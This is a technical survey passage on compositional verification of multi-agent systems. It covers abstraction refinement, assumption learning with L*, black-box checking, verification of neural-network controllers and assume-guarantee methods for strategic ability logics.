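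Each check then returns true, false or unknown, and a result of true or false also holds for the real system. The method covers the full μ-calculus, a logic that includes CTL, whereas AGAR covers only safety properties.

Shoham and Grumberg also save work by first checking each agent alone, treating everything that depends on the other agent as unknown. If either check gives a definite answer, the tool stops. Otherwise, it combines only the parts of the two checks that were unknown. In their small example, the property is that after any first step, an input signal implies that an output can follow. The combined check has only four nodes, each pairing a joint state with a part of the formula.

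To reduce the models further, the tool can start with an abstraction of agent 2 that records only the variables it shares with agent 1. According to Shoham and Grumberg, building this model takes almost no knowledge of agent 2. If the answer is still unknown, the tool finds a cause, such as a may step that is not a must step, and splits a block to resolve it. As in AGAR, the abstraction is correct by construction, so it doesn't need to be discharged separately. Agent 2 can have infinitely many states as long as the number of blocks is finite.

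### Agents with infinitely many states

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, in *Agent-Based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, show how to find the blocks for such agents. Each agent has its own list of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on its local state, and each consistent combination of answers is a block. When a check is inconclusive, the method adds a predicate for only one agent.

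Their example is an auction in which the price starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each bid. Every bidder stores the latest bid, an integer with no upper limit in the model, and stops bidding once that bid reaches a fixed budget. One question is whether the bidders have common knowledge that the auction ends.

For a bidder with a budget of 10, the first predicates are "the latest bid is 0" and "the latest bid is below 10", so all bids from 1 to 9 fall in the same block. The bidder can still be in that block after a new bid, so the abstract auction may go on forever and the answer is undefined.

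To refine the block, the method picks a step that the abstract model allows but the real bidder cannot make, such as a jump from 1 to 10. The formula for a real step sets the new bid to the old bid plus 1. With an old bid of 1, this contradicts a new bid of 10. A solver uses the contradiction to compute a Craig interpolant, a formula that follows from the first part (a real step from 1), contradicts the second (a new bid of 10) and uses only symbols that occur in both. Here the interpolant is "the latest bid is at most 2", which becomes a new predicate. Further rounds add predicates until each value from 0 to 10 has its own block, and the tool can then prove that the auction ends.

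The proof did not have to list the integers, because one short formula describes the step from any of them. Having infinitely many values is therefore not an obstacle in itself when formulas describe an agent's behaviour. However, the method is no longer guaranteed to terminate, because the general problem is undecidable. Even this auction needed about one predicate for every possible bid up to the budget, so the same proof would be very long with a budget of a million.

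### Contracts proposed by language models

Ordinary program code also translates into formulas. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose contracts for C and Rust functions, and a bounded model checker to test them. A bounded checker explores executions only up to a chosen limit, such as a maximum number of loop iterations.

In one example, a function reads four bytes from an address without checking that they exist. The language model first proposes the assumption that the address is not null. The checker finds a violation in which the address is valid but fewer than four bytes follow it. None of the function's observed callers can produce this input, so the language model strengthens the assumption to require four readable bytes. The checker then accepts the function, and every caller must ensure that the new condition holds.

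Like AGAR, this loop starts with a weak assumption and strengthens it. But AGAR computes each new assumption from agent 2, so agent 2 always satisfies it. A language model may instead propose an assumption that real callers violate, which would hide a genuine bug by removing its counterexample. The tool therefore uses a solver to check that the observed callers satisfy each new assumption. On 600 functions from VibeOS, an operating system written with substantial help from language models, the tool rejected 95 proposed changes over 611 rounds of refinement. Manual review confirmed 21 of the 43 defects the tool finally reported.

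On 29 Linux driver tasks with a known reachable error, the system found the error in 18, while the same model checker alone found it in 10. These tasks test bug finding. When the tool reports a function as clean, the result holds only within the chosen limits, and Sun and colleagues point out that checking the callers inside a project does not cover callers outside it.

### When the other agent is a neural network

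Now suppose a trained network with ten distance sensors controls robot 2. The first step of the AGAR loop stays the same, because a single block that allows every interface action over-approximates robot 2 under any policy, including one that can only be queried or one that its owner retrains every night. If robot 1 is safe against this model, nobody needs to analyse the network. Robot 1 would be safe if, before entering, it closed a barrier that robot 2 cannot pass and confirmed that the crossing was empty. The original crossing has no barrier, so the first check fails and the loop must use robot 2's policy.

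Replaying a counterexample from one exact state takes little compute, because each decision needs only one forward pass (a single evaluation of the network) and a model of how the robot moves and what its sensors read next. But robot 2 may start anywhere in a region, and AGAR's replay follows every state that it could be in. Running the network on a few of those states can show that a collision is real, but not that it is spurious, because some untried state may still produce it.

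Splitting a block is harder. For a finite machine, the tool looks up which states allow robot 2 to enter. For a network, it can split the block by a condition such as "robot 1 is within 3 metres". But before deleting the "enter" step from the nearer block, it must prove that no sensor reading in that block makes the network choose "enter", which requires bounding the network's output over the whole block.

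In an example from aircraft collision avoidance, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) plots a network's advisories and finds a region where they all appear to be the same. Since the plot samples only finitely many points, the paper uses a verification tool to establish that the advisories are the same throughout the region.

If the proof about a block fails, the tool can keep the "enter" step. A remains an over-approximation, so the loop will not certify an unsafe system. But the premise about robot 2 no longer holds automatically, because every step the tool deletes requires a proof about the network.

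The guarantee of termination is also lost in practice. Suppose the network uses one sensor with a range of 10 metres, enters when the reading exceeds 4.37 metres, and waits otherwise. After ten halvings, the interval around 4.37 is about a centimetre wide and still contains readings for both decisions. With ten sensors, dividing each range into 32 intervals can leave 32⁹, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, blocks on the boundary between "enter" and "wait". If the ten sensors are digital with 256 values each, the number of readings is finite, but the bound on the number of splits is about 10²⁴.

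To limit refinement, the algorithm in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) stops splitting a block once the network always or never chooses a given action in each piece, or once the pieces reach a set precision. Any piece still undecided at that precision must allow for both choosing and not choosing the action, so the final check can fail even when the system is safe. For policies that choose actions at random, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes lower and upper bounds on each action's probability over a block, and also refines by splitting blocks.

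In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann build predicate abstractions of planning problems in which a neural network chooses the actions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that this worked better than predicate abstraction that ignores the policy, and applied more widely than enumerating the states or bounded model checking. It also reports that the method needs the network's weights and a formal model of the task, that people had to supply the predicates, and that most of the optimisations work only for networks with rectified linear units.

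*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates the choice of predicates with a refinement loop. A counterexample can also be spurious here because the network might never choose its actions in those states, even if every step is possible in the task. In the paper's experiments, its tool was the only one that proved policies safe. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the approach to probabilities, which makes refinement substantially more complex.

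These results show that refinement can work when the policy's weights are known, but they cover only a single policy acting in a fully modelled task. At the crossing, the tool would also have to account for every move by robot 1 that could affect robot 2's sensors. If the policy can only be queried, the refinement loop can confirm real collisions by replaying them, but it can never justify deleting a step from the coarse model, so it can prove safety only when the coarse model is already sufficient.

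## Learning an assumption by asking queries

AGAR, the refinement loop of Bobaru and colleagues, builds its assumption from agent 2's transitions, so it needs access to them. An older method instead finds out which behaviours agent 1 can tolerate, and uses agent 2 only to check the result.

### The weakest assumption

Suppose nobody has built robot 2 yet, and we want to tell its future builder exactly what it must not do. The answer is the weakest assumption, the most permissive environment in which agent 1 still keeps its property. Păsăreanu and colleagues define it for an agent M₁, a safety property P and an interface. It is the machine W such that, for every agent M₂ that uses the interface:

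M₁ ‖ M₂ satisfies P if and only if M₂ satisfies W.

If M₂ satisfies an ordinary assumption, the system is safe, but a harmless M₂ may fail to satisfy it. By contrast, any M₂ that fails the weakest assumption W causes a violation of P.

When the robots act one at a time, the hand-written assumption for the crossing is stricter than W. W forbids robot 2 from entering only while robot 1 is inside, while the hand-written assumption also forbids robot 2 from entering while robot 1 waits at its entrance.

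A sequence of interface actions belongs to W exactly when M₁ cannot violate P while its environment follows that sequence. A model checker can decide this for any single sequence from M₁ and P alone, so we can test membership in W before we have built W.

### How L* finds an assumption

*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) automates the search for an assumption with Angluin's L* algorithm. L* reconstructs an unknown set of sequences as a finite-state machine, using two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a sequence is in the set. An equivalence query asks whether a candidate machine accepts exactly the set. If it doesn't, the reply must include a counterexample, a sequence that the candidate wrongly accepts or rejects.

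Here the unknown set is W. The model checker answers a membership query about a sequence t by checking ⟨t⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. Answering an equivalence query directly would require W itself, so the method uses the two premises of the simple proof rule instead:

1. Check ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ for the candidate A. If this fails, the counterexample is a sequence that A allows and W forbids. L* uses it to correct the candidate.
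2. If the first check succeeds, check ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩. If this also succeeds, the system satisfies P and the search stops.
3. If the second check fails, it produces a sequence that M₂ can perform and A forbids. Make a membership query about this sequence. If M₁ can violate P along it, the system has a real error. Otherwise A was too strict, and L* uses the sequence to correct it.

The search often stops before the candidate reaches W, because a stricter assumption suffices if M₂ satisfies it. The search always terminates. Each candidate has more states than the one before, so if the smallest machine for W has n states, L* proposes at most n − 1 wrong candidates. Once the candidate is W, the first check must succeed, and the second either succeeds or exposes a real error. The number of membership queries grows in proportion to kn² + n log m, where k is the number of interface actions and m is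 the length of the longest counterexample.

### An observation table for the crossing

L* stores the answers in an observation table. Each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each entry records whether the history followed by the continuation is in W. Histories with identical rows lead to the same state of the candidate.

The example uses three of the five interface actions: "1 enters", "1 leaves" and "2 enters". The other two, robot 1's arrivals and robot 2's departures, can happen whenever robot 1's program allows them.

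L* starts with the empty history and the empty continuation. No single action causes a collision. A sequence that robot 1 cannot perform, such as leaving before entering, also counts as safe because no collision can result from it. All the rows are therefore the same, and the first candidate has one state that allows every action. It fails the first check, which returns the counterexample "1 enters, 2 enters".

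The candidate was wrong because it treated the history "1 enters" like the empty history. Robot 2 can safely enter after the empty history but not after "1 enters", so L* adds "2 enters" as a second column.

| History | No continuation | Then 2 enters | State of the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | safe | safe | free |
| 1 enters | safe | collision | occupied |
| 1 enters, 2 enters | collision | collision | forbidden |
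| 1 leaves | safe | safe | free |
| 2 enters | safe | safe | free |
| 1 enters, 1 enters | safe | safe | free |
| 1 enters, 1 leaves | safe | safe | free |
| 1 enters, 2 enters, any action | collision | collision | forbidden |

The first three rows supply the states, and the others show where each action leads. Extending any of the first three histories by one action gives a row equal to one of the first three, so the table is complete enough to build a new candidate. Dropping the forbidden state leaves a two-state assumption that lets robot 2 enter in the state "free" but not in the state "occupied".

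This candidate passes both checks, which completes the proof. It passes the first because robot 2 can no longer enter while robot 1 is inside. It passes the second because robot 2's program marks robot 1 as near when robot 1 enters and keeps the mark until robot 1 leaves.

Oddly, the assumption returns to "free" after "1 enters, 1 enters", because the two columns do not distinguish that history from the empty one. This does not affect the proof, since robot 1 can't enter twice without leaving. But suppose robot 2 had an extra rule to treat the sensor as broken and go ahead after three entry signals without a departure. The second check would then produce a sequence that the candidate forbids, with "1 enters" three times followed by "2 enters". The membership query for this sequence returns "safe", because robot 1 can never perform it. L* adds the column "1 enters, 2 enters", which separates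 out a fourth state for histories that robot 1 cannot produce. The resulting candidate is the weakest assumption for these three actions, and the modified robot 2 satisfies it.

### Choosing the interface actions

A proof that succeeds with fewer actions in the assumption is valid, but a reported violation may be spurious. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' client-server example, if the assumption leaves out the action by which client 2 cancels its reservation, the tool reports that the server grants the resource to client 2 and then to client 1, as if both held it at once. In the real run, client 2 cancels before the server grants the resource to client 1.

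Their alphabet refinement starts with the interface actions that the property mentions. It replays each reported violation with all the interface actions. If the violation disappears, the method compares the two sequences, adds actions on which they differ, and restarts learning. For the two clients, four of the eight actions are enough, and the learned assumption has three states instead of eight.

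### When learning saves work

The 2008 journal article compares learning assumptions with checking the whole system at once. The table gives some of its running times in seconds, with one assumption for each division of the system into a component and the rest. A dash marks a run that exceeded 30 minutes or one gigabyte of memory.

| System | Learning, all interface actions | Learning, alphabet refinement | Whole system at once |
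|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station, 5 customers | – | 46.9 | 0.8 |
| Chiron, property 1, 5 event handlers | – | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Chiron, property 2, 5 event handlers | – | – | 1.5 |
| Rover arbiter, 2 users | 21.9 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Rover arbiter, 5 users | – | 35.2 | 27.7 |
| Rover arbiter, 6 users | – | 91.8 | – |

Checking the whole system was faster in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the arbiter with six users, where the whole-system check ran out of memory. Learning used less memory in some of the cases where it was slower, such as 7.8 megabytes instead of 13.4 for Chiron's first property, but a difference that small doesn't matter in practice. The case for learning therefore depends on how time and memory use grow with the size of the system, and only the arbiter was large enough to show learning overtaking the whole-system check.

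However, Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately chose from the harder properties in an earlier study, so their results understate the benefit of learning. That study tried thirteen properties of the petrol station and Chiron, and for most of them learning outperformed the whole-system check and produced single-state assumptions.

The choice of proof rule can also matter. For Chiron's second property, a symmetric rule succeeded where the simple rule had run out of time. The symmetric rule uses a learned assumption for each component, under which that component alone would guarantee P. Any violation of P must then break all of these assumptions, so the final step is to check that no sequence both violates P and breaks them all. With five event handlers, this took 57.9 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds to check the whole system directly.

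### When agent 2 can only be queried

If robot 2 is a sealed controller, membership queries and checks of the first premise still give exact answers, because they involve only robot 1. Tests of robot 2 can still refute a candidate assumption by finding a run that violates it, and a membership query then determines whether that run leads to a collision. But if the tests find no such run, the second premise remains unproved.

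Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, work out when tests can prove a property of such a system. They assume that the tester can reset it to a unique initial state, that it is deterministic, and that it has at most n states for some known n. Each test applies a sequence of inputs and records which ones the system accepts. Their most efficient strategy also uses L*, but to learn a model of the black box:

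1. Build a candidate model from the tests so far and model-check it against the property.
2. If the model violates the property, run the violating sequence on the real system. Either the system has a real error, or the run shows where the model is wrong and L* corrects it.
3. If the model satisfies the property, test whether the real system behaves like the model. Allow first for a system as large as the model, then for one state more, and so on up to n. Any difference goes back to L*.
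4. If no test finds a difference, the property holds.

To discharge an assumption A about robot 2, the tester would use A as the property.

The last round of testing can take extremely long. If the system has l states and p possible inputs, and n is the known upper bound on its number of states, the running time contains the factor pⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹. For a controller with five inputs and six states, this factor is 3,125 when the bound is ten states and about 3 × 10¹⁰ when it is 20.

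No strategy can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Peled and colleagues prove this with machines that work like combination locks, where each correct input moves the lock forward one state and each wrong one sends it back to the start. A robot that misbehaves only after a particular ten-digit code looks the same as a harmless one until somebody enters the code. Trying all 10¹⁰ codes at one per second would take more than 300 years.

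Locks are an extreme case. For almost all randomly generated machines, the number of tests needed to find an existing error grows only polynomially with the machine's size, but confirming that there is no error remains exponential in n − l. If n is unknown, the tester can run the procedure until time runs out. For a safety property, the tester can then conclude that either the system is correct or both the system and its shortest violation exceed a certain size.

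Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, measured the same difference between finding errors and excluding them. They simulated 77 models of real protocol implementations and embedded controllers, which together violated 310 safety properties. An average run found 90% of the violations. For the 118 violations where the tool could also learn the complete model, checking every intermediate candidate exposed the violation with an average of 3% of the queries needed to learn the complete model first. In one system with 3,966 states, candidates with about 14 states revealed five violations.

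When the tool had to continue until it found no more evidence of error, it used 92% as many queries on average, so the advantage nearly vanished. The benchmarks also suited the method, since all were deterministic finite machines that earlier projects had obtained by automata learning.

### Replacing the exact check with samples

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proposes a substitute for asking whether the candidate is exactly right, one that needs no bound on the number of states. The learner draws random examples and accepts the candidate if it agrees with all of them. For the second premise, each example is a run of M₂, and the candidate A agrees with it if A allows the run.

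Suppose that more than a fraction ε of M₂'s runs break A. The chance that q independent runs all miss this is less than (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). The number of runs for the i-th candidate is

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

With this many runs, e^(−εqᵢ) equals δ/2ⁱ. Summed over all candidates, these probabilities come to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. The probability that the search ever accepts a candidate that M₂ breaks in more than a fraction ε of runs is therefore at most δ, however many candidates L* proposes.

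For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first candidate needs (3.00 + 0.69)/0.001, or 3,689 runs. Each later candidate needs about 693 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 9,928. Reducing ε to one in a million multiplies these numbers by a thousand.

Like any bound from sampling, this one does not rule out violations and holds only for runs drawn the same way as the tests. Angluin gives an example of how much the sampled check can miss, in which the unknown set contains a single string of n bits. Finding that string exactly can take 2ⁿ − 1 equivalence queries, but the number of samples grows only linearly with n, because a learner that guesses the wrong string is still right about almost every sample. If robot 2 misbehaves only after one 40-bit pattern of signals, and all patterns are equally likely, 3,689 tests have about three chances in a billion of including that pattern.

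The proof about robot 1 remains exact, so a collision can occur only if robot 2 breaks the assumption. If the sampled runs come from the two robots operating together, collisions also occur in at most one run in a thousand, with the same confidence. But 2,996 collision-free runs of the two robots would support that bound directly, without any assumption, so the assumption is worth using only for its other benefits. If it is stricter than W, tests can reveal dangerous behavior in robot 2 before it causes a collision. The proof about robot 1 can also be reused with the next supplier's robot, which then needs only its own tests against the same assumption.

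### Using the weakest assumption as a requirement on a network

The weakest assumption depends only on M₁, the property and the interface, so an engineer can compute it before anyone has trained M₂. Păsăreanu and colleagues had earlier published an algorithm that computes it directly. If M₂ is a neural network, its size does not affect this computation.

M₂ can also be a perception network. Suppose a network uses robot 1's camera images to classify the crossing as "clear" or "blocked" at each step, and robot 1's controller enters immediately after two "clear" outputs in a row. M₁ is then the controller together with a model of both robots' movements. While robot 1 waits at its entrance, the weakest assumption is that the network never outputs a false "clear" directly after another "clear". A false "clear" after "blocked" is harmless, and a false "blocked" only causes a delay. The network's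 overall accuracy does not determine whether it satisfies this assumption. Of two networks that are wrong in 1% of images, one may make only isolated mistakes while the other makes the same mistake ten times in a row.

Engineers can test the network against this requirement, subject to the statistical limits above, or monitor it during operation. A monitor needs independent information about whether robot 2 is inside, for example from a pressure sensor in the road, because it cannot detect false camera reports from those reports alone.

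A monitor based on the weakest assumption can also raise the alarm too late. The weakest assumption about robot 2 is that it never enters while robot 1 is inside, so the monitor detects a violation only when the robots collide. The stricter hand-written assumption gives an earlier warning, because robot 2 violates it by entering while robot 1 is still waiting.

All of this requires a model of M₁ that a tool can check exactly. If robot 1's controller is itself a neural network, the answers to membership queries become uncertain too.

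### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next as its memory. We can extract an automaton from a recurrent policy by using L* to learn the policy's own behaviour. For each membership query, we reset the memory, feed in a sequence of observations and record the action. If the network is deterministic, each answer is exact.

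The first difficulty is that L* needs an entry for every observation in every state, and the robot with ten sensors has about 10²⁴ possible observations. Reducing each sensor to "near" or "far" leaves 1,024 observations, and for an automaton with 20 states the leading term kn² is then about 410,000 queries. Pellen and colleagues use a similar reduction in black-box checking, where an adapter translates a few abstract inputs into concrete inputs the system accepts. But a network may wait when an obstacle is 2 metres away and enter when the obstacle is 3 metres away, although both distances count as "near". If the adapter always translates "near" as 2 metres, the automaton records only the decision to wait. If the adapter picks a distance at random, the same query can return different answers, but L* requires consistent answers.

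Black-box checking also needs a useful bound on the number of states. A memory of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ states, far too many for exhaustive testing, so the equivalence check must rely on samples. The extracted automaton may then leave out actions that the network takes. Unlike AGAR's abstraction, it is therefore not guaranteed to be an over-approximation, and a safety proof for it does not carry over to the network.

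## Proving what an agent can achieve against an abstract environment

The properties proved so far describe what agents do. An engineer may also want to know what an agent could achieve if it chose well, for example whether robot 1 can get across no matter what robot 2 does. An agent, or a coalition of agents, has the strategic ability to achieve a goal if it has a strategy that enforces that goal.

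### A logic of ability

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds an operator for strategic ability to temporal logic. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ γ means that coalition C has a joint strategy that guarantees γ on every run, whatever the other agents do. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) gives the example ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩ G ¬fatality, which means that an autonomous taxi can drive in a way that ensures nobody is ever killed.

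Suppose that the two robots at the crossing no longer follow fixed rules and may enter, wait or stay inside as they like:

- ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ G ¬collision is true, because robot 1 can stay out of the crossing forever.
- ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ F across is false, because robot 2 can stay inside forever.
- ⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩ F (both have crossed) is true, because the robots can take turns.

If every agent sees the whole state, checking whether a coalition can achieve a goal is easy. The program grows a set of states, as it does when checking that a goal is inevitable, but it adds a state if the coalition has a move there that leads into the set whatever the other agents do.

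Real agents have imperfect information. Suppose a robot must turn left in corridor A and right in corridor B to reach its dock, but the corridors look identical to its sensors. Each corridor has a winning move, but no strategy wins in both, because the robot must make the same choice in states it cannot tell apart. A verification program therefore cannot pick the best move for each state separately. The literature also has two definitions of ability for such cases. In corridor A, the robot can "objectively" reach its dock, because turning left works there, but it cannot do so "subjectively", because that requires one strategy that works in every state the robot considers possible.

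### What imperfect information costs

*I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard check for memoryless strategies, which depend only on what the agent currently observes. The algorithm guesses a strategy that makes the same choice in indistinguishable states, deletes every transition the strategy never uses, and runs an ordinary CTL check on the rest. Guessing is the hard part because there can be so many strategies. A robot that can distinguish 400 positions and has four moves in each has 4⁴⁰⁰ memoryless strategies, or about 10²⁴¹.

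*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares how hard it is to verify strategic abilities in systems listed state by state and in systems described compactly, as in the input languages of practical tools. ATL* is more expressive than ATL because it allows any combination of temporal operators in the goal.

| Logic | System listed state by state | Compact description |
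|---|---|---|
| ATL, perfect information | polynomial time | EXP-complete |
| ATL, imperfect information, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL*, imperfect information, no memory | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |

Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time program could solve if it could get the answer to any NP problem in one step. P^NEXP is defined the same way, but the program gets answers to NEXP problems, whose solutions may take exponential time to check. He and colleagues correct an earlier paper that had classified both compact imperfect-information problems as NEXP-complete. If agents can also remember everything they have observed, checking what a coalition can achieve is undecidable in general.

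Since checking a given strategy takes much less computation than finding one, the search can use an unreliable method. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) use a language model to generate strategies as short lists of rules, such as "if robot 2 is inside, wait; otherwise enter". A model checker then accepts only the strategies it can certify. On a benchmark drawn from 4,211 small problems, the pipeline reached the right outcome 92% of the time. A certified strategy proves that the agents can achieve the goal, but a strategy may still exist when the search fails to find one.

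### Splitting a coalition's goal

Mikulski and colleagues reduce the search by checking the members of a coalition separately. They describe each agent as a module, a finite machine with state variables that it controls and input variables that other modules control. The input values determine which transitions the module can take. The modules run asynchronously, so the logic leaves out the "next step" operator.

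An assumption is also a module, but with some states marked as accepting. Only runs that visit an accepting state infinitely often count, as in a Büchi automaton. An assumption can therefore include liveness, such as "robot 2 always leaves the crossing eventually". For a coalition C whose goal is that each member i achieves its own goal ψᵢ, the rule is:

- For each member i, the agent's module together with its assumption Aᵢ satisfies ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ ψᵢ.
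- For each member i, the modules near i satisfy Aᵢ.
- Conclusion: in the whole system, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ (ψᵢ holds for every i in C).

When checking whether the nearby modules satisfy Aᵢ, the rule ignores variables that Aᵢ does not mention and merges repeated states. This lets a short assumption describe a long run in which little relevant to agent i happens.

A winning strategy for robot 1 in the abstract model also wins in the real system, because it uses only robot 1's own choices, which the check models exactly, and succeeds on every run the abstract environment allows, including every real run. The mere existence of a route across in the abstract model does not guarantee that one exists in the real system. When all the members follow their winning strategies together, each member's environment still behaves as its assumption allows, so all the individual goals hold at once.

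If no strategy wins in the abstract environment, the check is inconclusive. The rule can also fail for a more fundamental reason, which Mikulski and colleagues illustrate with two trains that share a tunnel. A signal shows the number of the train that may enter or leave. Together, the trains can ensure that each uses the tunnel infinitely often, because each can wait to return until the signal shows the other's number. But train 1 cannot ensure this for itself on its own, because the signal may stay on train 2's number forever or alternate between that number and red.

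A better assumption does not help, because it must hold for everything the neighbouring modules can do, including choices a cooperative train 2 would never make. Mikulski and colleagues point to a method by Finkbeiner and Passing that addresses this with contracts, which let one agent's strategy rely on what its partners' strategies will do.

Their own remedy is a second rule that divides the coalition into groups and searches for a joint strategy within each group. This rule is complete only in a weak sense, because the whole coalition may have to go into one group. In the worst case, the assumptions also grow until the check is as hard as checking the whole system. But if they are exponentially smaller than the system, the saving is exponential too. For agents with perfect memory, the first rule replaces an undecidable problem with separate checks that each take at most exponential time,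 although it may fail to prove a true claim.

### Building the environment from nearby agents

Two modules are at distance one if either reads a variable that the other controls. Modules at distance two are connected through one intermediate module, and so on. The engineer picks a distance k and uses only the modules within that distance of an agent to justify the assumption about the agent's environment.

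Suppose robot 2 shares a second crossing with robot 3, and robot 3 never comes near robot 1. At distance one, the model of robot 1's environment includes robot 2 but not robot 3, so it allows robot 2 to act as it would under any behaviour by robot 3. At distance two, the model includes robot 3's module, which rules out some of these actions. Mikulski and colleagues prove that an assumption justified at distance k remains justified at k + 1, so increasing the distance can only help the proof, though it makes the model larger.

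*STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) automates this step. Given an agent and a distance, the tool composes the modules within that distance of the agent and hides every variable except those the agent reads. It also removes the inputs these modules receive from other agents, so transitions that depended on those inputs become possible at any time. Unlike AGAR, the tool does not use counterexamples to decide where to add detail. Mikulski and colleagues leave such refinement to future work.

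### Experiments with factory robots and voters

In the factory experiments, robots carry packages from a production line to a storage area. The first goal is that the team can keep every robot's energy above zero until a robot delivers a package. Mikulski and colleagues guessed that robot 1 could deliver a package by itself, so they split the goal into "robot 1 can deliver" and "each robot can keep its energy above zero".

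The experiments used two algorithms, a depth-first search for a strategy and an approximation that is sound but may end without an answer. The table gives their times in seconds.

| Robots, locations, initial energy | States, whole system | Search | Approximation | States, split | Search | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8,170 | <0.01 | 0.6, inconclusive | 1,356 | <0.01 | <0.01, conclusive |
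| 2, 3, 3 | 110,000 | 0.02 | 13, inconclusive | 9,116 | <0.01 | 0.5, conclusive |
| 3, 2, 2 | 550,000 | out of time | out of time | 27,000 | <0.01 | 3, conclusive |
| 3, 3, 3 | out of memory | – | – | 440,000 | <0.01 | 58, conclusive |
| 4, 2, 2 | out of memory | – | – | 520,000 | out of time | out of time |

In the first two rows, the approximation was inconclusive until the goal was split. Mikulski and colleagues explain that the approximation works fairly well for single agents and poorly for coalitions. But the depth-first search had already solved both cases on the whole system within 0.02 seconds, so the practical gain is in the next two rows, where no method worked on the whole system.

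In another experiment, the robots had too little energy to deliver alone and had to work in pairs. The approximation was always inconclusive because each check still involved a coalition of two. Depth-first search on the split version succeeded with six robots in 0.36 seconds, whereas checking the whole system ran out of memory with four. With eight robots, the split version ran out of time.

In *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022) tested a voting scenario. Each voter picks one of two candidates and may show the vote to a coercer, who then decides whether to punish that voter. The property to verify is that voter 1 can ensure she is never punished unless she voted for candidate 1. The coalition has only one member, so its goal cannot be split among members, and any reduction in verification effort comes from simplifying the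 environment.

With four voters, the approximation took 30 seconds on the whole system, which had 279,000 states, and 0.5 seconds on the abstract one, which had 7,889. With five voters, the whole system had 6.4 million states and the check exceeded the two-hour limit, while the abstract check took 8 seconds. The abstract check took 135 seconds with six voters and exceeded the limit with seven. Both checks eventually exceed the limit because the number of states grows exponentially. Each additional voter multiplies it by 23 in the whole system and by 7 in the abstract one. The property is also easy to satisfy, because voter 1 only has to vote for candidate 1. The experiment therefore tests how well the tools handle large models rather than difficult strategies.

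STV+AGR lists every state explicitly, and a symbolic tool might handle larger systems. In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) found that symbolic algorithms for ATL* significantly outperformed explicit ones, but their algorithms do not split the system.

### Success with a given probability

Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski (2025), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the rules to goals such as "the coalition can deliver the package with probability at least 0.9". This is difficult because the probabilities of the individual goals do not determine the probability that all of them hold together. If a coin toss decides which of two robots gets across, each robot succeeds with probability 0.5, but the probability that both succeed is 0.

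Jamroga and colleagues illustrate this point with an example that cannot occur under their own definitions. Their example has two agents that can each achieve their own goal with probability 0.9, but no run satisfies both goals. Under the definitions, each agent has a strategy that achieves its goal with probability at least 0.9 whatever the other agent does, so both guarantees still hold when the agents play these strategies together. Each goal then fails with probability at most 0.1, and by the union bound both goals hold with probability at least 0.8. Individual probabilities can therefore be combined, but the resulting bound weakens with every agent added.

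Their solution keeps the individual goals free of probabilities. The most practical of their rules has three steps:

1. For each member of the coalition, find a strategy that always achieves its individual goal under its assumption.
2. Check that the nearby modules satisfy the assumptions.
3. Fix these strategies in the model of the whole system and verify that the coalition's overall goal holds with probability at least ρ, whatever the remaining agents do.

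The third step checks the whole system, which the method was meant to avoid. But the coalition's strategies are now fixed, so this is ordinary probabilistic model checking, and the compositional rules of Kwiatkowska and colleagues may help with it. The third step alone is enough to prove the conclusion. The first two steps find promising strategies, so a wrong assumption can waste time without making the final result false.

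Jamroga and colleagues also define an operator for "achieving at most" a goal. It holds if a coalition has a strategy under which every run that satisfies the goal remains possible, so the strategy enforces nothing stronger than the goal. ATL cannot express this operator, but checking it is no harder than checking ATL. They use it in further rules that estimate the coalition's probability of success from the runs its strategies are known to allow. The paper covers only deterministic strategies for the coalition and reports no experiments.

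### Contracts for goals that agents meet to a degree

Many goals can be partly met, and a team may have to decide which agent should accept a worse result. Dewes and Dimitrova (2025), in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, score each run between 0 and 1. The total combines a score for each agent's own task with a score for a shared safety requirement. For every sequence of events in the outside world, the team must achieve the highest total possible for that sequence.

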